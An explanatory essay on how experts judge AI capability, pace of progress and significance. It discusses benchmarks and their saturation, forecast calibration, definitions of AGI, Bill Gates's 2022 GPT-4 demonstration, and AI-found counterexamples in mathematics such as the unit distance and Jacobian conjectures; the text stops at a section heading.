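# How Experts Judge the Pace and Significance of AI Progress, and When a Technology Counts as Revolutionary

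## What AI can do, how fast it improves and how much it matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do things that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a contract, proving a theorem or writing software. Since 2022 most of the attention has gone to large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and produce new text, code or commands. New models arrive every few weeks, and researchers, company leaders and economists argue over what each one means. Much of that argument mixes three judgements that need separate evidence: what AI can do, how fast it improves and how much it matters.

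Capability is what a system can do now, and a test can often measure it quickly. Pace is how much capability improves per unit of time, so measuring it requires at least two results on the same scale from different dates. Significance is how much the technology changes the economy, science or daily life. These changes show up in output, wages and habits, and may take decades to appear.

How capable an AI system is, how fast it improves and how much it matters are separate judgements, and none of them determines the other two. Suppose a company builds a program that looks for broken bones in X-rays. In January it finds 60 of every 100 fractures, and in December it finds 95, as many as an experienced radiologist, but no hospital has bought it because insurers will not pay for its readings. Its capability is high and its improvement fast, but its significance so far is nil. If the program had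 instead stayed at 95 for ten years while every hospital in the country adopted it, its pace of improvement would be zero and its significance large. If it had climbed from 5 to 30 in a year, it would still perform poorly despite improving fast, but it might matter a good deal in a clinic that has no radiologist.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity.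 Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must take so long, because software reaches users over the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But the delay with electricity came after factories had begun to adopt it, so quick adoption shortens only part of the wait.

### Demonstrations and benchmarks

In a demonstration, observers see a working system and judge from it what the technology can do. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one in which an engineer asked its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, to design an operating system from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. This establishes that the model can produce such a system, but not how often the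 same request would succeed or whether earlier attempts failed.

Benchmarks measure how often AI systems succeed at tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so systems from different companies and years can be compared on the same questions. Its weakness is that it can become saturated, which means that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish one system from another.

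In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure a benchmark's saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. To keep very large benchmarks from looking too precise, they calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. On an invented benchmark of 400 questions where the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth 93, the standard error is about 7.5 points, R is 0.27 and the index is 0.93, in the highest of five bands. If the scores were 80 and 50 percent, the index would be about 0.01.

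By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones showed it more often. The count is uncertain, because more than half of the benchmarks moved to a different band when Akhtar and colleagues varied their settings, though the ranking changed little. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models all stuck at 20 percent would produce a high value too. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation, and only the height of the scores distinguishes it from saturation. A human-level score does not amount to saturation either, because models may still differ above it.

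AI models can go from failing most of a hard test to scoring nearly perfectly within a year. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in early 2026, and that Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88 percent. OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98 percent, which leaves only two points for measuring later progress on this tier.

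Replacing a saturated test makes combined scores harder to compare over time. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models by their average over many tests, dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond in September because it was saturated, and added harder material. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that over two revisions in a single week, Claude Fable 5.1 went from 66 points to 53 and GPT-6 Astra from 61 to 53. The five-point lead disappeared although neither model had changed. A combined score is a reliable measure of pace only if the tests behind it are the same at both dates or the method corrects for the change.

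### Forecasts and how to grade them

A probability forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. When many people answer, the median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size, so a few extreme ones hardly move it. An interval gives a range instead of a single number, and it can express two different things.

An interval may describe disagreement between people. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. An interval may also describe the error in a measurement. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, its capabilities index. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with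 a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the scores give little reason to rank one model above the other.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them occur. A single event cannot show whether someone is well calibrated, because that takes dozens of answers. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. The experts who gave a probability of 81 percent did better on that question than those who gave 30 percent, but the lower forecast could still be well calibrated, since events with a 30 percent chance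 should happen three times in ten. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful, by giving the average rate for every question.

A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on political and economic events. That skill may not carry over to an unprecedented technology. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. The specialists know the systems better, but they cannot have a track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI before it happens.

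### AI in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering; Epoch AI puts the rate for models without that step at 6 points a year. AI now proves some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. It also operates ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Abilities are uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at programming. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none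 met the institute's standard for an employee. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent evaluator, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. Another METR team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (discussed in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Effects on business are more modest. In a November survey of firms, summarised in NPR's *Democrats win House by largest margin in 50 years* (2026), one in five reported measurable, widespread productivity gains, about half saw some gains, and about 30 percent either did not use AI or found it too soon to judge.

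### Artificial general intelligence

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" has no fixed comparison group. People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks to test or way to combine the results. Matching the typical worker is a much lower standard than matching the best specialist in every field.

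Definitions also differ in what they measure. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework of 2023 grades systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they cover. Its reason for leaving out real-world use, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, is that legal, ethical or safety concerns can keep an able system off the market. Other definitions turn on the effects. Sarma and colleagues collect more than half a dozen, including these:

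| Term | What AI must do | What the term measures |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, older survey wording | Carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human | Capability |
| High-level machine intelligence, 2023 survey wording | Outperform humans at every task | Capability |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains | Capability |
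| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |
| Transformative AI | Cause a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Significance |

One label in the table covers two quite different thresholds, and even a small change in wording can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. For "full automation of labor", the median was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how the question was asked. Sarma and colleagues list the gap among the survey's framing effects.

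More evidence about the systems does not settle such differences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute that began when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI. The same thing happened this autumn. Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived at the September launch of GPT-6 Astra. In November the business scholar Ethan Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2, which beats Astra on several benchmarks, but called it only "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A forecast of AGI therefore means little unless it comes with a definition of the term.

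### Four views and two disputes

Experts judge the same AI systems in four main ways. Some think a single demonstration can show that a technology is revolutionary, as Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates concluded after an OpenAI model passed a biology exam. Others think a technology becomes revolutionary only through its economic and social effects. A third group judges the pace of progress by measured trends, such as those in a capabilities index or the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes the time horizon as how long humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. Sceptics argue that demonstrations and test scores overstate progress. Ramez Naam supports this view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* with data on how AI performs in everyday work inside OpenAI and Google.

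These positions conflict less often than their holders suppose. Gates and the people who wait for economic effects disagree about significance, while Naam and the trend-readers disagree about capability and pace. Someone can accept Epoch AI's trend line and still not call AI a revolution until its effects appear in productivity statistics. How much change counts as a revolution is partly a choice, so measurements alone can't settle it.

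Evidence can settle two of the disputes, though. One is whose forecasts were accurate. Settling it requires a record of what happened and enough forecasts to judge calibration, each with a date and a definition of the predicted outcome.

A person's surprise at a new capability reflects their earlier expectations as well as anything AI has done. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled surprised its own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz read the same estimate and was not surprised, because he had already made large revisions to his expectations. The worth of surprise as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the surprise would be if progress had sped up than if it had not.

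## The view that a single demonstration can reveal a revolution

In his essay *The Age of AI has Begun* (21 March 2023), Gates wrote that two demonstrations in his lifetime had struck him as revolutionary. The first was of the graphical user interface, in 1980, and the second was of an unreleased OpenAI model, in 2022. Both times he judged the technology significant on the spot, before it had a mass market.

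### The two demonstrations

A graphical user interface lets people control a computer by pointing at icons, windows and menus, whereas earlier computers required typed commands. Charles Simonyi, a programmer at Xerox's research centre in California, showed one to Gates in 1980. They immediately started brainstorming about what they could do with a computer that was so easy to use. Simonyi later joined Microsoft, which went on to build Windows. Gates writes that their thinking after the demonstration helped set the company's agenda for the next 15 years.

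The second case began in mid-2022, when Gates, who had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016, challenged them to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam. AP courses teach college-level material to American high-school students, and the exams are graded from 1 to 5. The model had to answer questions that OpenAI had not specifically trained it for. Gates chose biology because he thought the exam tested critical thinking as well as recall of facts. He expected the work to take two or three years.

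OpenAI came back within months. In September its staff gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions, and it got 59 right. It then answered six open-ended questions, and an outside expert gave the exam a 5. The group then asked it a question unrelated to science, which was what you say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought the answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given. He concluded that he had just seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface.

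Accounts of the evening differ on when it happened and who graded the exam. On his podcast, *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (2023), Gates dated the challenge to June and the demonstration, before about thirty people at his house, to early September, a gap of about three months. Business Insider, writing about the same episode, dated the demonstration to August. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that Digital Scholarship excerpts, put the gap at five months, and Gates told a Microsoft Research podcast in 2025 that it was about six. Even six months is far short of two years, so the grader's identity matters more than the dates. The New York Times account names a Ms Voss, who worked at OpenAI, as the grader, whereas Gates credits an outside expert. Both may have taken part, but grading open-ended answers requires judgement, and an OpenAI employee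 had an interest in the result.

The accounts also differ on how sceptical Gates had been. In the essay he says that he set the challenge because he was so excited about OpenAI's work. On the podcast he said he had considered the June version "kind of an idiot savant" with no practical use, and had hoped that the challenge would give him three years to work on HIV and malaria. Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024) quotes him telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he had been "very skeptical". Gates told Konrad, who interviewed him for Forbes in early 2023, that his doubts were technical. He had thought that language models would hit a ceiling unless developers gave them an explicit store of knowledge and rules of logic. Gates could have been excited about the project and still doubted that it would work, but the essay alone does not show how firmly he had expected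 this method to fall short, and his surprise is hard to interpret without knowing that.

### What persuaded him

Gates's reasons imply three criteria, though he does not list them. He named the test before anyone knew whether a model could pass it, so OpenAI could not pick a task that its model happened to do well. He ruled out specific training on the questions, so that a high score would not just reflect memorised answers. He also wanted evidence of an ability that went beyond biology. As a young programmer, he had written programs that filled sentence templates with random nouns and verbs and occasionally produced something funny. He told Konrad that passing the exam would convince him that a model could represent things "in a deeply abstract form" and was doing more than a statistical trick of that kind.

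None of this applies to the 1980 demonstration, because Gates had set Simonyi no test whose score could be inflated. He was convinced because he and Simonyi could immediately imagine many new products. A graphical interface would make almost any program easier to use, so its value did not depend on one application succeeding. In 2022, by contrast, Gates started to think about what AI could achieve over the next five to ten years only after the exam had persuaded him that the model had the ability.

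The two cases needed different evidence because a demonstration shows more of a graphical interface than of a language model. Someone who watches a graphical interface for ten minutes has seen most of how it works, and the main uncertainty is whether people will buy it. A language model can give an unlimited number of answers, so someone who watches one for an evening sees only a few dozen and must guess how good the others would be. Choosing the exam in advance makes that guess more reliable, but by less than Gates supposed.

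His conclusion was also narrower than the word "revolutionary" suggests. In the same essay he wrote that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought "strong AI" substantially closer. He meant systems that can do everything a human brain can and would probably set their own goals, and he thought the key advance needed to build them could be a decade or a century away. He did expect today's kind of AI to improve quickly, and predicted that developers would largely fix its invented facts and wrong sums in less than two years. So Gates thought AI could matter as much as the microprocessor or the internet without being a big step towards AGI, and the demonstration hardly changed his view of when human-level AI would arrive.

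### His later judgements

In October 2023 Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. He acknowledged that many good people at OpenAI, including Altman, disagreed and that he might be wrong. He still saw room for improvement in cost and reliability over the next two to five years.

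The plateau did not come, as the steady rise of Epoch AI's capabilities index shows. In fairness to Gates, the fastest gains came from reasoning models, which OpenAI first released eleven months after the interview. Other models have improved less than half as fast. Someone who assumed that methods would stay as they were in 2023 would have been right to expect slower progress, but not a standstill.

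By August 2025 Gates had changed his mind about the pace. *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that 'surprises' even him* (Coacci, 2025) quotes a CNN interview in which he said that AI was improving "at a rate that surprises me". His example was deep research, a feature that gathers and summarises material on a complicated question, which he tried out a few times a day. He added that AI could not yet do the most complex coding, and that people in the field disagreed on whether that was a year or two away or closer to ten.

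Gates goes further in his annual letter of January 2026, which Pringle (2026) reprints in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*. He writes that AI will change society more than anything else humans have created, and that he does not expect progress to level off before AI exceeds human abilities. He warns that missed deadlines for AGI give people the false impression that it will never arrive.

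In less than three years, Gates went from ranking AI alongside the personal computer and the internet to ranking it first among all human inventions. The 2022 demonstration cannot explain the change, because he had already seen it when he gave the lower ranking. He had since spent three years using the products and watching them improve. The demonstration was enough for him to count AI among the major technologies of his lifetime, but not to judge where it ranked among them.

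The demonstration helped Gates even less in predicting how fast AI would improve. He repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred. AI passed the exam in months instead of years, and the plateau he expected never came. Early in 2023 he also told Konrad that AI was nowhere near scientific invention, which he thought might be possible in five or ten years. AI now proves well-known conjectures, so if mathematical proofs count as scientific invention, it took less than four years.

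### Three other accounts

Like Gates, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and one of OpenAI's original funders, was won over by the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-4. On the website of Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, he describes the moment that convinced him. In July 2022 he asked GPT-4 how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a lightbulb. GPT-3 had replied that it takes only one, but the bulb has to want to change, which is the punchline of an old joke about psychologists. GPT-4 replied that it takes four, three to deal with the ladder and the bulbs and a fourth to issue a citation because the wattage is wrong.

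Hoffman concedes that this is probably not the best possible joke on the subject, but he was struck that it fitted only restaurant inspectors. He had also given many earlier models lightbulb jokes to complete, so he had a rough baseline, which a first-time user lacks. Still, one prompt is a tiny sample. He relied only on his own judgement to assess the answer, and he shortened it for publication.

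In *Brave New Words*, Salman Khan, who runs the free teaching website Khan Academy, describes his own demonstration that summer (Khan, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, showed him an AP biology question, and he and the model gave the same answer. Khan thought it might have been luck, so he asked the model to explain the answer, then to explain why the other choices were wrong, and then to write an original question of the same kind. It wrote one, and then ten more. Guessing would produce the right choice one time in four or five, but not an explanation of every choice. Each response made luck or a memorised answer less plausible.

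Sébastien Bubeck set the most demanding test of the three. He was then a mathematician at Microsoft. In 2021 he had seen OpenAI's image generator draw a chair in the shape of an avocado, and had concluded that such models could grasp and combine concepts, but he still believed they could not reason. He told the Microsoft Research podcast that he spent a year trying to prove mathematically that they never could. He brought his results to a meeting with Gates and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research, along with a problem he thought no language model could solve. Gates suggested they try it on the new model, which solved it immediately. Bubeck said this changed his life. He later led the team that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

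A single demonstration was the right kind of evidence for Bubeck's question because he had claimed that something was impossible, and one counterexample refutes such a claim. The demonstration does not show that the model reasons reliably, or that it would solve a second problem of the same type.

These accounts are not four independent confirmations, because all four men were looking at the same model in the same few months, mostly at the invitation of the company that made it. People who saw an early version and were unimpressed had less reason to write a book about it. Some experts, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were unimpressed even after the public release of ChatGPT. The accounts are still evidence that the model could do more than one prepared task, since Hoffman, Khan and Bubeck each chose at least some of their own questions, on subjects as different as lightbulb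 jokes and mathematics.

### Whether the model had seen the exam

Gates's condition that OpenAI should not train for the questions is the hardest for an observer to check. An exam is useless as a test of understanding if the answers are in the model's training data, and GPT-4 learned from a huge amount of public text. Khan's story gives some grounds for concern. The question in his demonstration came from the website of the College Board, which runs the exam. He also recalled on Gates's podcast that OpenAI had asked to use Khan Academy's large library of AP biology questions "to either evaluate or train", though in his book he mentions only evaluation.

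OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the company did not train the model specifically for the exams in the report, which include AP biology. Staff also checked whether the exam questions appeared in the training data. They removed the spaces and symbols from each question, took three random 50-character strings from it, and searched the training data for them. If any string matched, they labeled the question contaminated. They found one contaminated question among the 60 multiple-choice biology questions and none among the six open-ended ones. GPT-4 answered 58 of the 60 correctly, and excluding the contaminated question changed its score by less than 0.1 percentage points. It earned 85 percent of the marks on the open-ended questions and a 5 overall.

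This search would miss a lot. OpenAI admits that a small difference in wording can hide a match, and AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* calls the method brittle because it wouldn't detect a question with new names and numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that newsletter, also found clear signs of memorisation when they gave GPT-4 easy programming problems that the competition site Codeforces had published at different times in 2021. The model's training data ended in September 2021, and it regularly solved problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

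The same cut-off date makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the open-ended biology questions. OpenAI took them from the 2022 exam, which students sat in May, about eight months after the bulk of the training data ended. GPT-4 also did not do best on the exams that overlapped most with its training data. OpenAI labelled 92 percent of the AP English Literature questions as contaminated, and GPT-4 scored only a 2 on that exam. This second point is weaker, because many of the matches may be passages from well-known books, which could have been in the training data even if the exam was not.

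These figures describe versions of GPT-4 from early 2023, and OpenAI may have used other questions at Gates's house. But a later version of the same model earned the same grade on questions that were mostly or entirely new to it, so memorisation probably doesn't explain what Gates saw.

The choice of subject is a bigger problem for his conclusion. Gates named the exam himself, so OpenAI could not choose a flattering one, but he happened to pick a subject in which GPT-4 did well. On both AP English exams, GPT-4 scored a 2, the same as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. If Gates had asked for a 5 in English literature, which surely requires critical thinking too, OpenAI could not have met his challenge that September, or for some time after. In programming contests on Codeforces, GPT-4 ranked in the bottom 5 percent. Even in biology, it was only one grade better than GPT-3.5, which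 scored a 4.

A test outside OpenAI's control produced more modest results. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) describes how researchers gave GPT-4 a university exam on algorithms. GPT-4 scored 24 points out of 40, about the same as the average student, while its predecessor scored 20.5. The improvement was clear, but probably not large enough to stun an audience. The grader knew which answers came from the model, which could have raised or lowered its score.

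### Admired demonstrations that led to little

Several well-known demonstrations impressed experts just as much and changed very little. The Segway, an electric scooter that balances on two wheels, excited prominent technology investors before its inventor, Dean Kamen, unveiled it in December 2001. Kamen predicted that it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. It worked exactly as he had shown, but it was expensive, too slow for roads and too big for pavements. Production ended in 2020. In 2018 Google played recordings of its Duplex software phoning a hair salon and a restaurant in a strikingly human voice. The company chose which calls to play. A year later it acknowledged that human operators had started about a quarter of the calls in the actual service, and Duplex remained a niche product.

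IBM's Watson is the hardest case for Gates's approach, because it met nearly all of his criteria. In February 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! in a test IBM had named years in advance. The clues were new to the machine and covered almost every subject, and viewers could easily imagine a version that advised doctors. IBM spent the following decade trying to build one, and sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

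IBM's engineers built Watson to find short answers to quiz clues. It covered many subjects but could do only that one kind of task, and each new use required a great deal of further work. GPT-4 took a biology exam and then, without any adjustment, advised on how to comfort a father. Nobody graded that answer, and Gates mentions it almost as an afterthought, but it is better evidence of a general technology than the 59 correct exam answers because it is the part of the demonstration that Watson could not have matched.

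The Segway, by contrast, worked as intended but failed because of its price, traffic rules and people's habits. More testing on a stage would not have exposed these problems. Even a carefully designed demonstration is weak evidence on such matters.

### Two successes as a track record

Gates chose his two examples in 2023, when he already knew that the graphical interface had succeeded. Suppose an investor considers 20 demonstrations revolutionary over forty years, and two of them succeed. She may well remember only those two, although she was wrong about the other 18. Her list of examples would then look the same as that of someone who made only two predictions and got both right. We could tell them apart only with records made at the time that included the failures. Gates partly met this standard in 2022, when he told OpenAI in advance what result would impress him, but his essay doesn't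 list any demonstrations that excited him and later failed.

The demonstrations that struck Gates as revolutionary also leave out important technologies. His essay compares AI to the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, but none of these four was among them. When Konrad asked for a historical comparison, Gates named the personal computer, the graphical interface, the internet and AI as the four most important milestones in digital technology. Only the graphical interface and AI had struck him as revolutionary in a demonstration, so someone who relied on that test would have missed the internet.

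Gates was not a neutral observer either. After 1980 he ran the company that put a graphical interface on most of the world's personal computers, so he did much to make his own judgement come true. Xerox's managers had the same technology in their own laboratory and earned little from it. Gates also had a stake in AI, since Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and, as Hoffman notes, announced another $10 billion in January 2023, two months before the essay appeared. His successes are therefore weaker evidence of foresight than an outsider's would be, though he could still be right, and he had been willing to tell OpenAI that its approach would stall.

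### Seeing early what statistics show late

The best reply to these objections is that the alternative, waiting for economic evidence, is slow. A technology shows up in economic statistics only after many people have bought it and learned to use it. Microsoft released the first version of Windows in 1985, five years after Simonyi's demonstration, and Windows did not sell in large numbers until about 1990. More than four years after Gates saw GPT-4 pass its exam in September 2022, most firms still do not report widespread productivity gains from AI.

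Khan's experience shows the value of starting early. Within days of his demonstration, he and a colleague had access to the model. Khan Academy then held a hackathon for about forty employees, who had signed confidentiality agreements. They ran into invented facts, bad arithmetic and high costs, and worked on ways around them. For example, when the model graded a student's work, its math improved dramatically once they had it write out its own reasoning first. By the turn of the year the team was rapidly building prototypes, and in 2023 it launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo. Khan could do all this without knowing whether AI would transform the economy, because he had seen for himself that a machine could now explain a biology question well.

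How far to trust a demonstration therefore depends on how much would be lost if it proved misleading. If GPT-4 had been a dead end, Khan would have lost a few months of work by a small team, which was worth risking for a chance to give every student a tutor. The Segway's backers, by contrast, had to pay for a factory before they found out how few people wanted a Segway.

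## How specialists decide that an AI result in their own field is a breakthrough

Gates is not a biologist, so he needed an exam and a grader to judge the model's answers. Specialists can compare an AI result in their own field with what they and their colleagues have already tried. Mathematicians and computer scientists had to do this repeatedly in 2026, as AI solved one famous problem after another. In their comments, they keep asking whether the field thought the problem was important beforehand, whether anyone can check the answer, whether the method contains a new idea or only a long search, and how much of the work people did.

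### The unit distance conjecture

If you place a given number of points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? With five points the maximum is seven, according to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews (2026) reprints, but the exact answer soon becomes too hard to find as you add points. On a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point has four neighbours at distance one. If you shrink the spacing to a fifth of a unit, it has twelve, because a point three steps across and four steps up is also exactly one unit away. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős took this method much further and conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, which would mean that the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than the number of points.

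In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* cites an estimate by the mathematician Will Sawin that the new arrangements gain about 1 percent in pairs each time the number of points doubles. Even a gain this small contradicts the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed gain that continues forever.

There was evidence that the problem mattered even before it was solved. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. On 16 April, five weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, put it on a list of his top ten. Bloom had also disputed an earlier claim about AI. In October 2025, as SoylentNews reported, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution,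 and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

Bloom and eight other mathematicians checked the new proof and published their reactions in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because a proof would have seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

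Gowers's research group has a rough way to measure this difference. They define the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no answers, an expert without them could try all 2^k combinations, so the difficulty is about 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs once the hints are right. Ten answers give about a thousand combinations, and thirty give about a billion. A machine can therefore make up for missing insight by trying every combination only when the hints amount to a small number of answers.

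Gowers guessed that the disproof needed few hints. The first would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to use a sequence of ever more complicated number systems, though he doubted that this would make the rest routine. This third step is not obvious, because Erdős's grid corresponds to one simple number system, and taking larger and larger pieces of a richer one gives Erdős's old result again. The model instead kept the size fixed and changed the number system at every step.

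The experience of Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, suggests that Gowers's count is too low. Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using richer number systems. He had thought of making the systems ever more complicated, but that approach is intimidating and often fails, and he made no progress. So he had most of the hints and still did not find the answer. He also warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

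Melanie Matchett Wood is more sceptical. She believes the nine of them would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and they had spent as long looking for one as they later spent on the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. She also points out that a single success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

Even so, Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it had taught mathematicians something new. He thought it showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected, but that it brought no new geometric tools. The model produced the argument in one attempt, and people then simplified it. Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting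 in itself, rather than as a sign of what might come next.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. A map is locally reversible if two inputs that are very close together never give the same output, and globally reversible if no two inputs do. Some maps are locally reversible but not globally reversible. For example, if you wind a string round a drum, neighbouring bits of string touch different spots, but points one full turn apart can lie over the same spot. The conjecture held that if a map uses only addition and multiplication and is locally reversible, it is also globally reversible.

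In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable. His casual post on X gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. The map takes three numbers to three numbers, and it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this by hand. A longer but routine calculation shows that the map is locally reversible everywhere.

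Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, wrote on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example was extremely quick to verify, but he thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map. To be locally reversible, the map has to satisfy about 1,300 equations, but its three formulas have at most 120 adjustable coefficients each. An example that is hard to find and easy to check is ideal for a sceptic, who does not have to trust the company or understand the model's method.

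The formula does not show why it works, but mathematicians later worked out an explanation, and Tao wrote his own version. The map amounts to multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which generally has three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear expression, so three inputs can share an output. One step of the argument still looks like a miracle to Tao, who can verify it but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

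In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample map with independent software. They noted that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The conjecture remains open for maps in two variables.

Specialists' sense of which results are important does not extend far beyond their own field. The quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen had never heard of the Jacobian conjecture before AI disproved it. A batch of OpenAI results that summer affected him much more, because it included a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he feels the importance of such problems in his "bones".

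### The Unique Games Conjecture

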